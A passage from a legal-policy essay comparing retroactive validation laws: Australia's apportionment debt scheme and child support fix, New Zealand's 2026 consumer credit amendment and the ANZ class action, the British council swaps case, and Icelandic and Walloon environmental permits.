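Schedule 3 sets up the compensation scheme. Michael Lye, the department's secretary, describes it as a one-off payment of up to A$600 for each eligible debt raised before 5 December 2025. The amount depends on the size of the debt, not on the error in it, so nobody has to recalculate the debts. The government planned to take applications for one year. Anyone who accepts a payment releases the government from every claim over apportionment and can't take part in a class action about it.

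The validation reaches back to 1991, but the scheme covers only debts for periods that fall at least partly after 19 September 2003. The department justifies this cutoff by saying that amendments in 2003 made apportionment clearly unlawful for most benefits, but its officials had said that the unlawful use dated from at least 1991. Some people with older debts may have lost a legal argument and received nothing in return, although the minister can extend the scheme.

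Whether the money is enough depends on how much the agency overcharged, which nobody knows exactly. The average debt was A$810. If the sample is typical, about 2.3 million debts were too high by a fifth of their value, which suggests a total overcharge of roughly A$370 million. The department expected to receive applications for 1.6 million debts and reject about 595,000 because apportionment had not affected those debts. Paying the maximum on the rest would cost around A$600 million.

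The scheme's total payments could therefore come close to the total overcharge or even exceed it, but they match individual losses much less accurately. Someone whom apportionment undercharged can collect a payment, while someone who was overcharged but never hears of the scheme gets nothing. More than half of the potentially affected debts belonged to people who no longer received benefits, and these people are the hardest to reach.

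### What the Ombudsman and other critics objected to

The Ombudsman did not oppose validation. In a submission to a Senate inquiry, Anderson (2025) accepted that it would provide some legal certainty and that the scheme would go some way towards compensating people. He said the government had not consulted his office directly about the bill, although his reports seemed to have informed it.

Anderson rejected one of the department's main arguments against a waiver, that it would be unfair to people with ordinary debts, who would still have to pay. He replied that the two groups differ because the agency had broken the law in one group's case. This is a good answer for the wrongly calculated part of a debt, but a weaker one for the rest, which most people would have owed under a lawful calculation too.

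Anderson's most serious objection concerned criminal convictions. Services Australia refers suspected fraud to prosecutors, who must prove the material facts beyond reasonable doubt, and apportionment may have inflated the amounts. In November 2023 prosecutors told the agency that two people convicted in cases involving apportionment were still serving custodial sentences. The bill did not directly address such cases. A payment of A$600 does not remedy a wrongful conviction, and even someone who did commit fraud may have received a longer sentence because the amount was wrong. Anderson also doubted that twelve months was long enough to reach everyone eligible.

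The Australian Greens' *Ministers must answer why Social Services keep breaking the law* (2026) made a broader complaint about unequal treatment. The party's spokesperson Penny Allman-Payne said that families on benefits face penalties when they break the rules, but "when the government does it it's like it never happened". Her comment overlooks the compensation, but it describes the legal effect of a clause that treats the old decisions as never having been invalid.

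### Chaplin and the lawful method

A separate dispute concerned what the agency should have done instead of apportioning. If a payslip covered a week that straddled two benefit fortnights and did not show the days worked, the old rule did not make clear which fortnight the wages belonged to.

The test case concerned Matthew Chaplin, who received youth allowance in 2014 and 2015 while working irregular shifts at a grocery store. He had mistakenly reported his after-tax pay instead of his pre-tax pay. The agency learned of this from the tax office and in 2019 claimed a debt of A$911.98. A tribunal set that decision aside, but in August 2024 a more senior panel of the tribunal fixed the debt at A$806.16. It reasoned that Chaplin earned each week's wages on the Sunday, when the working week ended.

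On 15 July 2025 the Full Federal Court rejected that reasoning because people earn wages on the days they work. Two of the three judges still arrived at A$806.16, for different reasons. The third, Justice Kennett, thought the Act allowed only one correct answer for each fortnight, whatever evidence was available. In his view, officials could not count wages towards a debt if they could not show when Chaplin had earned them.

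Chaplin relied on this dissent when he appealed. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) gives the example of A$473.55 that his employer paid him on 14 August 2014 for the week of 4 to 10 August. A benefit fortnight had ended on 6 August, and the evidence did not show whether he had worked before or after that date. The department wanted to count the whole sum in the fortnight he received it. Chaplin argued that the department could not count any of it.

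On 17 June 2026 all five judges agreed with the department. The Act said that income "is to be taken into account", and the judges could not accept that Parliament meant officials to disregard wages they knew a person had received. Officials who could not tell when the person had earned the wages had to count them in the fortnight when the person received them.

More than A$806.16 was at stake. *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) described the case as deciding how satisfied the government must be before it recovers a debt. A win for Chaplin would have made many old debts hard to prove, because shift rosters from ten or twenty years ago are difficult to find.

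But the case did not test the validation. Neither side defended apportionment, because both sides' readings of the law ruled it out. Neither raised a constitutional question, and the judges mentioned the 2025 Act only in a footnote. For most new calculations, Parliament had also already replaced the method that the High Court endorsed. An official calculating a debt from Chaplin's payslips today would know the pay periods but often not the days worked, and would have to apportion the wages under section 1117D.

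### The child support repair of 2026

Within four months of the 2025 Act, Parliament passed another retroactive correction. Australia's child support formula normally requires the parent who provides less care to contribute to the child's costs, and a parent with less than 35 per cent of the care is meant to receive nothing. A 2018 amendment accidentally created an exception. Suppose two parents share care equally until their son moves in with his mother, who then has 85 per cent of the care, and nobody reports the change for two months. Under the amended law, the father's drop to 15 per cent counted from the day of the move, but the mother's increase counted only from the day of the report. A parent's duty to pay ends above 65 per cent, but the mother was still recorded at 50 per cent for those two months, so she could owe the father child support for that period.

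Services Australia noticed the problem in February 2019 and decided not to apply the law, because the results would look "unfair and nonsensical". The department told the agency to follow the law but, according to the Ombudsman, knew or should have known that the agency was not doing so. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.1) Bill 2026* (2026) reports four attempts to draft a correction between 2019 and 2025, none of which reached Parliament. By March 2024 the problem might have affected 16,600 parents, and applying the law would have created an average debt of about A$560 per case.

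In January 2026 the Ombudsman published a report that found the agencies had knowingly broken the law. De Silva reports in *Bureaucrats blasted over child support payment loophole* that Anderson compared the case to Robodebt. Anderson objected more to the secrecy than to a retroactive correction. He wrote that if the government meant to change the law retroactively, it could have announced this publicly while it continued to disregard the old rule.

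The government had promised legislation two months earlier, and it introduced the bill on 5 February, nine days after the report. The bill denied child support to parents with less than 35 per cent of the care, applied this to assessments back to July 2008 and validated the agency's past refusals to pay. It did not affect finalised court cases. The opposition did not resist the bill. The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs (2026) recommended it after receiving ten submissions, without holding public hearings. The bill became Act No. 30 of 2026 on 1 April, according to the Commonwealth of Australia Gazette's *Acts of Parliament assented to* (2026).

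This correction is easier to defend than the validation of apportionment because the 2018 anomaly was a drafting error, and enforcing it would have taken money from the parent who provided most of the care. Relationships Australia (2026), a family support organisation, supported amendments that make the system work as Parliament intended.

However, the same bill also validated a practice that did not result from a drafting error. When new tax figures arrived in the second half of a month, the agency delayed the new assessment by an extra month to give parents time to adjust. A worked example in the child support statute showed that this was wrong, and the bill repealed the example. The Ombudsman had not investigated the practice, and nobody has established how many families it affected.

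### What the government paid for each validation

Parliament passed a third law of this kind in November 2025, to validate wrong start dates for child care subsidies since 2018. According to the Parliamentary Library's comparison, the three laws treated the people who lost by them differently. The apportionment law offered payments to anyone with an eligible debt, the child support law offered nothing, and the child care law offered compensation only if the validation took someone's property in breach of the constitution.

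Who held the money explains the payments better than fault does. Services Australia used apportionment for decades because it misread the law, and the government paid. But the government paid nothing for the child support that Services Australia withheld for years, even though the agency knew the law required it to be paid. The government had collected the apportioned debts, while the unpaid child support had stayed with other parents. Paying it would have meant either charging those parents or spending public money on an entitlement that Parliament never meant to create.

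Compensation also makes it more expensive for a government to break the law and legalise the breach later. But the deterrent is limited when the government sets the amount it owes, and when the agency at fault does not pay from its own budget. Under the 2025 Act, the payments come from general revenue.

More of these laws are likely. By November 2025 Services Australia had registered 144 cases in which it might not be complying with the law. It thought 16 of them needed legislation, and it was still following the practice in 12 of those.

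## New Zealand bank loans, and the British swaps that Parliament did not rescue

The Australian government validated its own miscalculations, whereas in 2025 the New Zealand government proposed a retroactive law for private lenders. It could have greatly reduced what two banks, ANZ and ASB, owed to customers who were already suing them. New Zealand's Parliament passed the law in May 2026 but exempted that lawsuit. British banks had fared worse. In 1991 a local government auditor persuaded the courts that their interest-rate swaps with councils were unlawful, and the British Parliament passed no law to save the contracts.

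### What a lender forfeited under section 99(1A)

New Zealand's Credit Contracts and Consumer Finance Act 2003 requires lenders to disclose the terms of a loan at the start, and "full particulars" of any change the two sides later agree. Before 2015, a lender that got this wrong could not enforce the loan until it had corrected the mistake. But in 2013 the High Court ruled that a finance company that had made proper disclosure two and a half years late could still collect the interest for that period. Parliament responded with section 99(1A), which covers loans made from 6 June 2015. The borrower is now not liable for the "costs of borrowing", meaning interest and fees, for as long as the disclosure remains faulty, but still has to repay the sum borrowed.

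Suppose Tom borrows NZ$10,000 at 10 per cent and pays only the interest. The lender's letter gives his monthly payment as NZ$82.33 when it should be NZ$83.33, and nobody notices for two years. Tom has paid NZ$24 too little, yet he owes no interest for those two years, so the lender loses about NZ$2,000. It would have lost the same amount if it had never told him the interest rate.

Banks called this disproportionate. In a June 2024 letter, released in the *bundle of documents relevant to retrospective change to liability* from MBIE, the business ministry, the New Zealand Banking Association described a hypothetical drafting error that went unnoticed for three years across a NZ$2 billion loan book. The lender could forfeit around NZ$500 million, even if no borrower had suffered harm. Because it would already have paid part of the interest to its depositors, it could lose more than it had earned.

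The Commerce Commission, which then enforced the Act, believed that some lenders had started paying proper attention to disclosure only because of section 99(1A). The association doubted that there was evidence for this, but the Commission's view is plausible. If a lender is liable only for the harm it causes, it has little reason to look for small errors, because hardly anyone will sue over NZ$24.

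In December 2019 Parliament accepted part of the banks' argument and allowed courts to reduce the forfeiture where that would be "just and equitable". The change applied only to interest and fees from that month on. According to MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), the government at the time chose not to backdate it. The later bill is therefore hard to present as correcting an oversight.

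### The Commerce Commission's settlements and the class action

ANZ's error was small for each customer but affected a great many. Venning (2026), in *Simons v ANZ Bank New Zealand Limited*, traces it to software that the bank began using in May 2015 to write letters about loan changes. The software left out accrued interest that ANZ had not yet charged, so most of the letters contained wrong figures. ANZ fixed the fault a year later, after customers complained, and reported it to the Commission in June 2017.

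In March 2020 ANZ admitted to the Commission that it had failed to exercise the care, diligence and skill of a responsible lender. It agreed to pay affected customers about NZ$35 million in total, including NZ$5.6 million it had already paid to about 101,500 people. ASB settled separately with the Commission, also over its duties as a responsible lender, and its settlement included compensation.

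The Commission had established that something went wrong and obtained money for it through these settlements, but it had left open whether customers could also reclaim their interest. The settlements were not binding orders, and ANZ's admission did not concern the disclosure rule that triggers section 99(1A).

Customers of ANZ and ASB sued in 2021. The ANZ class eventually had about 17,000 members, far fewer than had received faulty letters, because section 99(1A) does not cover loans made before June 2015. The ASB class had nearly 276,000 members, according to a case note by nzbloglex (2026). The Court of Appeal made the case an "opt-out" class action, which includes every affected customer unless they choose to leave. In December 2024, the Supreme Court refused the banks permission to appeal (Courts of New Zealand's *ASB Bank Limited v Anthony Paul Simons* (2024)).

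Andrew Beavan and Mei Lim represented the ANZ customers. In November 2015 they fixed the interest rate on a NZ$250,000 loan, and ANZ told them by letter to pay NZ$579.57 a fortnight instead of the correct NZ$581.91. Over the next three years they paid about NZ$180 too little, and ANZ later sent them NZ$927.58 in compensation. They claimed back NZ$40,248.84, all the interest and fees they had paid from the date of the letter until they moved to another bank in 2019.

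### The bill of 2025 and the ministry's case for it

In its letter, the Banking Association asked the government to repeal section 99(1A) with effect from June 2015. It described a weaker alternative, backdating the courts' discretion, as "very much less preferred". The Maxim Institute, a think tank, reports that Andrew Bayly, the minister who received the letter, would not recommend a retrospective change without further analysis, citing "constitutional and natural justice issues".

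His successor, Scott Simpson, introduced a bill on 31 March 2025 that adopted the weaker alternative. It allowed a lender to ask a court to reduce or cancel the forfeiture for any breach since June 2015, and it covered lawsuits already under way, including the class action. It did not declare the banks' letters adequate or abolish the borrowers' claims.

MBIE had compared two ways of backdating the discretion, one that exempted pending lawsuits and one that included them. The two scored equally on protecting consumers and producing just outcomes. The version that included the class action scored higher on the third criterion, simplicity, because it put every lender under the same rule. MBIE found it "inoffensive" to include the pending case, though it acknowledged that this would conflict more with legal principle.

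MBIE expected the effect on ANZ and ASB to be significant but "probably not existential". It worried more about smaller lenders, which might leave the market or lend less if courts ordered them to refund years of interest. The Commission had by then resolved disclosure problems from the period with 15 active lenders and was investigating four more. MBIE acknowledged in its analysis that it did not know how much any of them might owe. It had assumed, but could not confirm, that the sums could be large enough to restrict credit.

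Even if that assumption was right, it did not justify interfering in the class action, because a law covering only future lawsuits would have protected the smaller lenders just as well. MBIE effectively conceded this when it wrote that the pending case had very little potential to harm consumers.

The public debate centred on a much larger number. RNZ's *Banks warn lending disclosure regulations threaten financial system* (2025) reported a Reserve Bank estimate that disclosure breaches could have a NZ$12.9 billion impact on the financial system. According to ANZ's *RBNZ modelling confirms systemic risk from loan disclosure errors* (2025), the Reserve Bank modelled the wider effect by taking the level of breach in the original class action and applying it to the interest on home loans at every bank. The result therefore depends on the assumption that other banks had made errors on a similar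 scale. The claimants' campaign, Banking Class Action, quoted the Reserve Bank's caution that its results "do not immediately suggest a systemic effect".

### The objections and the exception for one lawsuit

The parliamentary committee that examined the bill received 1,543 submissions against the retroactive change and 15 in favour. The opponents included members of the class action, legal academics and constitutional experts. According to the Finance and Expenditure Committee's *Credit Contracts and Consumer Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), almost all of them objected particularly to changing the law that applied to a lawsuit in progress. Some commercial lawyers defended the change. Simpson Grierson's *Retrospective CCCFA changes spark constitutional debate* called it exceptional but justified, arguing that borrowers with real losses could still claim and only windfalls would be lost.

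On 7 October 2025, while the bill still covered its case, ASB agreed to pay NZ$135,625,000 to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. The two banks had earlier rejected settlement offers of NZ$300 million as excessive, according to a critic of the bill quoted by RNZ (2025). The bill probably weakened the customers' bargaining position, because it might soon have allowed a court to award them much less. The settlement comes to about NZ$490 for each ASB customer, before lawyers and litigation funders take their share. Justice Venning approved it in January 2026, partly because the outcome of a trial was uncertain.

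On 20 October 2025 the committee recommended exempting only the class action, by name. It had considered exempting every pending lawsuit, but members had heard of no other case that relied on the old law and did not expect one while the bill was before Parliament. They agreed on the exemption unanimously, but Labour and the Greens still opposed backdating, and the committee recommended the bill itself only by majority.

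The government accepted the exception the same day. ANZ's chief executive, Antonia Watson, complained that if MPs thought the old law potentially unfair, "they should have changed it for all" (RNZ's *Government compromises on consumer finance law change* (2025)). Simpson Grierson's *Consumer credit law reform* similarly noted that a lender sued later over the same kind of mistake could ask for leniency, while ANZ could not.

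This complaint has some force, because the exception treats lenders differently according to when their customers sued. But removing the exception would instead have been unfair to the customers, who had spent four years on a lawsuit under the law as it stood. ANZ had also chosen to defend the case knowing that Parliament had declined in 2019 to backdate the discretion.

### What the exception was worth

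Justice Venning ruled on the ANZ case on 4 May 2026, while the bill was still before Parliament. ANZ argued that it had to disclose only the new interest rate and how long it would last, both of which were correct in the letter. He held that "full particulars" included the new payments, which had to be accurate. He also refused to excuse an error of NZ$2.34 as trivial, because it recurred every fortnight and the customers depended on the bank to calculate the amount.

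ANZ then argued that section 99(1A) allowed borrowers to refuse to pay interest but not to reclaim interest they had already paid. Venning disagreed. He reasoned that the bank was not entitled to interest for which its customers were not liable, and that another section required lenders to refund money they were not entitled to receive. He also rejected the bank's claim to a reasonable price for lending the money, because allowing it would have defeated the purpose of the Act.

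He found that the breach ended in November 2018, when the couple fixed a new rate and received an accurate letter. ANZ therefore had to refund NZ$32,728.42, about 180 times what the couple had underpaid. He called this "perhaps extreme" and refused to add interest because the refund was already a kind of penalty.

The judgment also suggests that the couple might have received nothing under the bill as introduced. As an alternative, they had claimed NZ$6,000 in statutory damages, which a court may reduce if that is just and equitable. Venning thought ANZ had a strong argument for reducing the sum to nothing, because the error had left the couple better off. A court with the same discretion over the forfeited interest might well have cancelled that too, so the exception may have been worth the entire NZ$32,728 to them.

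ANZ (2026) appealed, saying that the consequences were out of proportion to any harm. It put its maximum liability at about NZ$125 million, or roughly NZ$7,350 per customer. The appeal seems to have been still pending in November 2026, when the bank reported its annual results. According to News Wire's AI-written article *ANZ New Zealand annual profit falls 7 per cent to $2.36 billion* (2026), the bank set aside NZ$125 million for the case. That is about a twentieth of its profit for the year, so this lawsuit alone did not threaten its solvency. The figure does not show whether similar claims could have ruined a small lender.

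### The Act of June 2026

The bill passed its third reading on 28 May 2026 and received royal assent on 5 June. Most of it took effect on 1 July. New Zealand Parliament's *Credit Contracts and Consumer Finance Amendment Act 2026* (2026) makes the consequences of faulty disclosure depend on the date of the loan and on whether the loan falls within the ANZ case.

| Loan | What the lender loses |
|---|---|
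| In the ANZ class action | All interest and fees for the period, unless ANZ wins its appeal |
| Any other loan made from 6 June 2015 to 30 June 2026 | All interest and fees for the period, unless the lender persuades a court to reduce the amount |
| Made from 1 July 2026 | Nothing automatically, but a court may cancel some or all of the interest and fees if the borrower suffered loss and the order is just and equitable |

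The middle row contains the retroactive part. It applies "regardless of any right" that existed before the change, and it would apply to any other lawsuit that a court of first instance had not yet decided. The Act has no general exception for pending cases, but it protects one set of claimants, whom it identifies by their court file number.

The beneficiaries are lenders that made disclosure errors between June 2015 and December 2019 and have neither settled with their customers nor lost in court. Nobody knows how many there are. ANZ could benefit if another of its errors from that period came to light. Borrowers from these lenders keep their claims, but a lender can now ask a court to reduce them. A borrower who could once demand the interest back because a letter contained an error may now have to argue about how much harm the error did.

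Under the Act, settlements that lenders had already made with the Commission remain binding, as do formal undertakings they had given it. A bank that had promised to pay compensation cannot use the new law to avoid paying.

The Act also moved supervision of consumer credit from the Commission to the Financial Markets Authority (FMA), which took over on 1 July 2026. The Commerce Commission's *Transfer of responsibility for regulation of consumer credit* describes this as a way to give financial markets a single conduct regulator. There is no sign that the move was a punishment for the ANZ and ASB cases. Unlike the Hamburg police law, the Act gives the overseer more powers. The FMA can order a lender to stop offering loans or to correct a breach, and disobeying without a reasonable excuse carries a fine of up to NZ$300,000. The FMA was also due to inherit active cases, according to MinterEllison's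 *CCCFA Amendment legislation passes third reading* (2026).

However, Parliament also repealed the duty of directors and senior managers to make sure their companies obeyed the credit law. The Banking Association had asked for this in the same letter of June 2024. Over two years, the banks got one of their two requests in full and a weaker version of the other.

### Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham

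In the 1980s many British councils traded interest-rate swaps with banks. In a swap, one side pays a fixed rate of interest on a notional sum and the other pays a variable rate, but neither lends the sum. A council that receives a fixed 10 per cent on £10 million and pays the variable rate gains £200,000 a year if that rate is 8 per cent and loses £400,000 if it is 14 per cent. The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham entered into almost 600 swaps, on notional sums totalling about £6 billion, many times its actual debt. Most were bets that interest rates would fall, but British rates doubled between the spring of 1988 and the autumn of 1989.

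Anthony Hazell was the council's auditor, appointed by the Audit Commission, a public body that oversaw the auditing of local government. He could not cancel the swaps himself, but a 1982 Act let him ask a court to declare items in the accounts unlawful. Several banks joined the case to defend the contracts. The lower courts disagreed about some of the swaps. On 24 January 1991 the House of Lords held that councils had no power to make any of them, because a swap was not incidental to a council's power to borrow. The contracts had therefore never been valid, and banks could not collect what councils owed under them.

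The ruling affected scores of banks and more than a hundred councils. The banks' losses are usually estimated at several hundred million pounds, but that figure largely reflects what councils would have owed had the swaps been valid. Banks later recovered part of the money they had paid out, but not the profits they had expected from the swaps. Westdeutsche Landesbank, for example, had given Islington council £2.5 million at the start of a swap, and Islington had paid back about £1.35 million before it stopped. The bank recovered the difference, and in 1996 the House of Lords allowed it simple but not compound interest. In 1998, in a case brought by Kleinwort Benson, the Lords also let banks reclaim payments they had made under a mistake about the law.

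The banks are generally understood to have lobbied for a law to validate the swaps, but the government did not introduce one. The explanation that follows of the government's reasons is an inference from the circumstances, and a firm account would require the ministers' own papers.

### Who would have paid

The British banks had a better claim to rescue than ANZ because, unlike ANZ, they had made no error in dealing with a customer. The councils had signed the contracts freely, then escaped their losses because they themselves had broken the law. A validation law would only have held both sides to what they had agreed.

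But the money would have come from local taxpayers, whom the limits on councils' powers were meant to protect. In early 1991 the British government was trying to abolish the poll tax, a deeply unpopular local tax, and a law that raised local taxes to pay banks would have been hard to defend. The highest court had also given a final judgment against the banks, whereas in New Zealand no court had yet ruled on the banks' liability when the government introduced its bill.

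Hazell's right to go to court also mattered. By the time anyone could propose a validation law, a court had upheld his objection, and its ruling had the protection that judgments have against retroactive laws. New Zealand's Commerce Commission instead settled with ANZ and ASB. Customers received compensation without a long trial, but they had to establish the meaning of section 99(1A) themselves.

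They managed it because they had lawyers and outside funders, who could pursue the case for years and campaign against the bill. Tibshraeny (2025), in *Controversial law change will no longer benefit ANZ in class action*, describes fierce criticism of a government that seemed to be rescuing two large banks. The exception depended more on how well borrowers were organised than on how badly they were harmed. A borrower from another lender may have received a much worse letter than Beavan and Lim did, but no lawsuit represented that borrower, and the committee treated the absence of other lawsuits as a reason not to exempt anyone else.

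British local taxpayers had run no campaign, and many probably did not know what a swap was, so organisation cannot explain why they were protected. One reason was that the cost of a rescue would have appeared on their tax bills. In New Zealand, a borrower who loses part of a claim under the 2026 Act receives no bill and may never learn that the claim existed.

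## Icelandic salmon farms and Walloon building permits

The New Zealand and British disputes were purely domestic. In Iceland and in Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking region of Belgium, opponents of two retroactive laws could also rely on European environmental law, which neither parliament could amend. In 2018 Iceland's parliament, the Althing, took 13 days to help two salmon companies whose licences an independent board had annulled. The European body that objected needed more than four years to get the law changed, and the companies had obtained new licences long before then.

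The main rule in both Iceland and Wallonia was the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive. Before the authorities approve a project likely to affect the environment significantly, the developer must study its effects and the public must have a chance to comment. Environmental groups and others concerned must also be able to challenge the approval before a court or another independent body. Iceland is not in the EU, but it must apply the directive under the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, which extends much of EU law to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) checks that these three countries comply.

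### Why the board annulled the licences

A fish farm in Iceland needs a licence from the Food and Veterinary Authority and a pollution licence from the Environment Agency. In December 2017 the agencies approved plans by Arctic Sea Farm and Fjarðalax to expand salmon farming in Patreksfjörður and Tálknafjörður, two fjords in the Westfjords. The companies wanted to increase production by 14,500 tonnes, to as much as 17,500 tonnes.

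Opponents appealed to the Environmental and Natural Resources Board of Appeal (Úrskurðarnefnd umhverfis- og auðlindamála), an independent body that reviews official decisions in this field and can annul them. The board annulled the licences in two rulings, on 27 September and 4 October 2018. It explained in a later case that it did so partly because the companies had not discussed alternatives to their plans or compared the environmental effects.

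An alternative might be a smaller farm, a different fjord or closed tanks. The fault was procedural, as the Icelandic government later stressed, but it mattered because officials who see only the developer's preferred plan can't tell whether a less harmful one would have been practical.

On 26 September, coincidentally the day before the first ruling, the EFTA Surveillance Authority had closed an earlier case against Iceland over poor access to environmental justice. It was satisfied because the Althing had widened rights of appeal in June.

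### The amendment of October 2018

The fisheries minister, Kristján Þór Júlíusson, prepared a bill within days. Fish Farmer's *Iceland’s premier steps into fish farm row* reports that the prime minister, Katrín Jakobsdóttir, also became involved in the national controversy. The amendment took effect on 10 October, 13 days after the first ruling and six days after the second.

The EFTA Surveillance Authority translated the new text, Article 21c of the Fish Farming Act, in its letter to the Icelandic government, *Complaint against Iceland concerning the application of Directive 2011/92/EC to fish farming* (2020). The article applied whenever a fish farm lost its operating licence because of "flaws in issuing the license". The minister could then issue a temporary licence for up to ten months and reissue it once. A company had three weeks to apply, and officials could not stop the farm during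 that time or while the minister considered the application.

The temporary licence had the same scope as the annulled one and could be based on the same documents. The minister could, but did not have to, set conditions such as a deadline for correcting the fault or a reduction in the farm's size. The licence was "a final decision at the administrative level", so nobody could appeal against it to the board.

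The ban on appeals seems the most important of these provisions. The board had just found that officials had approved the farms without the necessary information, and the Althing responded by letting a minister approve them again on the same information, without review by the board. The amendment was retroactive in the broad sense, because it changed the consequences of rulings the board had already made, although it did not declare the old licences valid.

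Since 2017 the environment minister had been able to exempt a business temporarily from holding a licence. The government used that power for both farms, so the Althing did not need to change the pollution law.

### The jobs argument

Fish Farmer's *Iceland fish farms get temporary licences* reports that the board's decision drew strong protests from coastal communities that had hoped the expansion would bring jobs and prosperity. Some kind of temporary permission was reasonable, because small fishing communities have few other employers, a company can't easily pause a farm full of live fish, and the companies could correct the fault without starting again.

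But the amendment allowed more than this argument required. Many of the hoped-for jobs depended on the expansion, which the companies could have postponed. A narrower law could have let the companies keep their existing fish and barred them from adding more until they had completed the assessment. Instead, the temporary licences covered everything the annulled ones had, unless the minister chose to reduce their scope.

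In April 2019 the companies' consultants published the missing analysis in *Framleiðsla á laxi í Patreksfirði og Tálknafirði* (Gunnarsdóttir and Steingrímsson, 2019), a supplement meant to correct the faults the board had found in the assessment. By October the two agencies had issued new licences based on the old assessment and the supplement. The companies then dropped their lawsuits against the board's rulings.

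This supports the government's view that the defect could be corrected. However, a comparison of alternatives is much less useful once a farm is operating. The directive gives the public a say while all options are open, but by April 2019 the companies had a strong interest in concluding that their existing sites were the best.

### ESA's objections and Iceland's defence

ESA received two complaints in late 2018. Iceland defended the temporary licences as interim measures that required the companies to either correct their assessments or challenge the board's rulings in court. It added that interested parties could sue, and that the board had criticised the procedure rather than the substance of the assessments.

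ESA's internal market directorate rejected this defence in a letter of 14 April 2020 that set out its preliminary view. It relied on judgments of the EU's Court of Justice that allow a state to repair a faulty assessment after the event, provided such repairs remain exceptional and do not become a way round the rules. Under those judgments, the new assessment must cover the harm the project has already done as well as its future effects.

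The directorate thought Article 21c met none of these requirements. The minister could demand a repair but could also grant a licence without one. The article was not limited to exceptional cases, and a company did not have to assess the harm since the farm began. The public had no right to comment on a temporary licence. The directorate considered the licences' temporary status irrelevant.

Iceland had a reasonable defence on the facts, since the ministers had imposed conditions and the companies had done the work. But a company could have met those conditions by suing the board instead of correcting its assessment. ESA was also judging the law itself, under which the next minister might have demanded less.

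The directorate also objected to the ban on appeals to the board. Environmental associations with more than 30 members can normally appeal to the board, but to challenge a temporary licence they had to go to an ordinary court and show that the licence affected them directly. That is difficult for a group that acts on behalf of nature, and the directive is meant to give such groups wide access to review.

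### From the formal notice to the 2023 Act

Iceland's environment ministry (Umhverfis-, orku- og loftslagsráðuneytið) gives the later dates in a 2023 memo to a parliamentary committee, *Minnisblað að ósk umhverfis- og samgöngunefndar vegna 390. máls*.

| Event | Date | Time since the first ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment takes effect | 10 October 2018 | 13 days |
| Iceland confirms the new licences | 7 October 2019 | 1 year |
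| ESA's preliminary view | 14 April 2020 | 1 year 6 months |
| Iceland's reply | 25 May 2021 | 2 years 8 months |
| ESA's formal notice | 15 December 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Reformed law takes effect | 1 July 2023 | 4 years 9 months |

Iceland caused much of the delay. ESA had asked for a reply to its preliminary view by 14 June 2020, and Iceland answered eleven months late. In its reply, the government defended its position but promised amendments.

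A formal notice is the first official step in proceedings that can end in the EFTA Court, which hears cases about EEA law in the three countries. According to Fish Farmer's *Iceland fish farm policy ‘broke EEA rules’* (2022), the former environment minister, Guðmundur Ingi Guðbrandsson, responded to news of the notice by saying the government had already made the necessary amendments. His claim was premature at best, because four days after that article appeared, the ministry's official answer to ESA relied on a draft bill that was still in public consultation.

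The Althing passed *Lög um breytingu á lögum um hollustuhætti og mengunarvarnir, lögum um fiskeldi* in May 2023. The act keeps temporary licences but allows them only in special, exceptional cases. If the board has annulled a licence because of a faulty assessment, the company must work on correcting the assessment while the temporary licence lasts, and must assess the project's effects from its start. The Food and Veterinary Authority now decides on temporary licences instead of the minister. It must publish its proposal and give the public a week to comment, and opponents can appeal to the board within a month.

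These changes address ESA's main objections, though a week is a short time for comments. The Act also lengthened the temporary licence from ten months to a year, still renewable once. A farm can therefore operate for up to two years after the board annuls its licence, unless the board annuls the temporary one too. In 2025 the environment and energy agency, Umhverfis- og orkustofnun, applied the reformed rules to a fish farm at Reykjanes, using the parallel power in the pollution law.

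The dispute does not seem to have reached the EFTA Court, but it is unclear how ESA's case formally ended. The ministry told the committee in January 2023 that ESA's representatives had appeared to accept its position at a meeting the previous June, and mainly wanted the bill to pass, though this is only the ministry's impression. Even a formal closure would not necessarily mean that ESA was satisfied. EU Law Live's *ESA closes 60 cases to increase its efficiency* reports that ESA once dropped 60 cases to save resources, without deciding that the countries concerned were complying.

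Opponents had also complained to the committee that monitors the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on public rights in environmental decisions. That complaint was still pending in May 2022, according to Umhverfis-, orku- og loftslagsráðuneytið's *Staða máls ACCC/C/2019/168 hjá eftirlitsnefnd Árósarsamningsins* (2022).

The farms remained. The authorities renewed Arctic Fish's licences in the two fjords in 2024 and refused a request from angling groups to suspend them (Fish Farmer's *New bid to suspend Arctic Fish licences rejected*, 2024). But the board has not become noticeably more timid. It later annulled a licence for 10,000 tonnes of salmon in another fjord because officials had not properly weighed the risk of disease and parasites (Fish Farming Expert's *Appeal board puts the brakes on new farms in Icelandic fjord*). WeAreAquaculture's *Arnarlax license for a 10,000-tonne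 salmon site revoked in Iceland* adds that the board partly annulled a second licence there. This is some evidence against the EDPS's fear, in the Europol case, that a supervisor will soften its next decision after legislators override one.

### How the Walloon decree moved permits out of court

Wallonia's parliament acted more directly. On 17 July 2008 it passed a decree (a regional statute) that "ratified" a list of permits officials had already issued. The permits covered building and operations at the Liège and Charleroi airports, two extra tracks on the railway between Brussels and Charleroi, a sewage works, and a private management and training centre at La Hulpe. The oldest dated from 2003, while those for the management centre were only weeks old.

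People living near the airports and the railway had challenged several of the permits before the Conseil d'État, Belgium's highest administrative court. Van Cleynenbreugel writes that the regional parliament passed the decree while the cases were pending. The Conseil d'État can annul official decisions but not legislation, and ratification gave the permits the status of legislation. Residents could then challenge them only before the Constitutional Court, which can consider only certain grounds and can't review compliance with every rule of environmental law.

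The decree therefore protected the permits from a court rather than an overseer, but the same method would work against an appeals board like Iceland's. For each permit, the decree merely stated that "overriding reasons in the general interest" existed, and the legislators did not have to argue that the permit was lawful.

There are reasonable arguments for letting a parliament approve large public works. Lawsuits can delay a railway for years, and elected members have a better claim than officials to decide whether a region needs one. The directive at the time reflected this reasoning. It exempted projects whose details a legislature had adopted in a specific act, on the assumption that the parliamentary process would inform the public and examine the effects as well as the directive's own procedure would. Belgium's courts asked the Court of Justice whether the Walloon decree qualified for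 this exemption.

### The test in Boxus and Solvay

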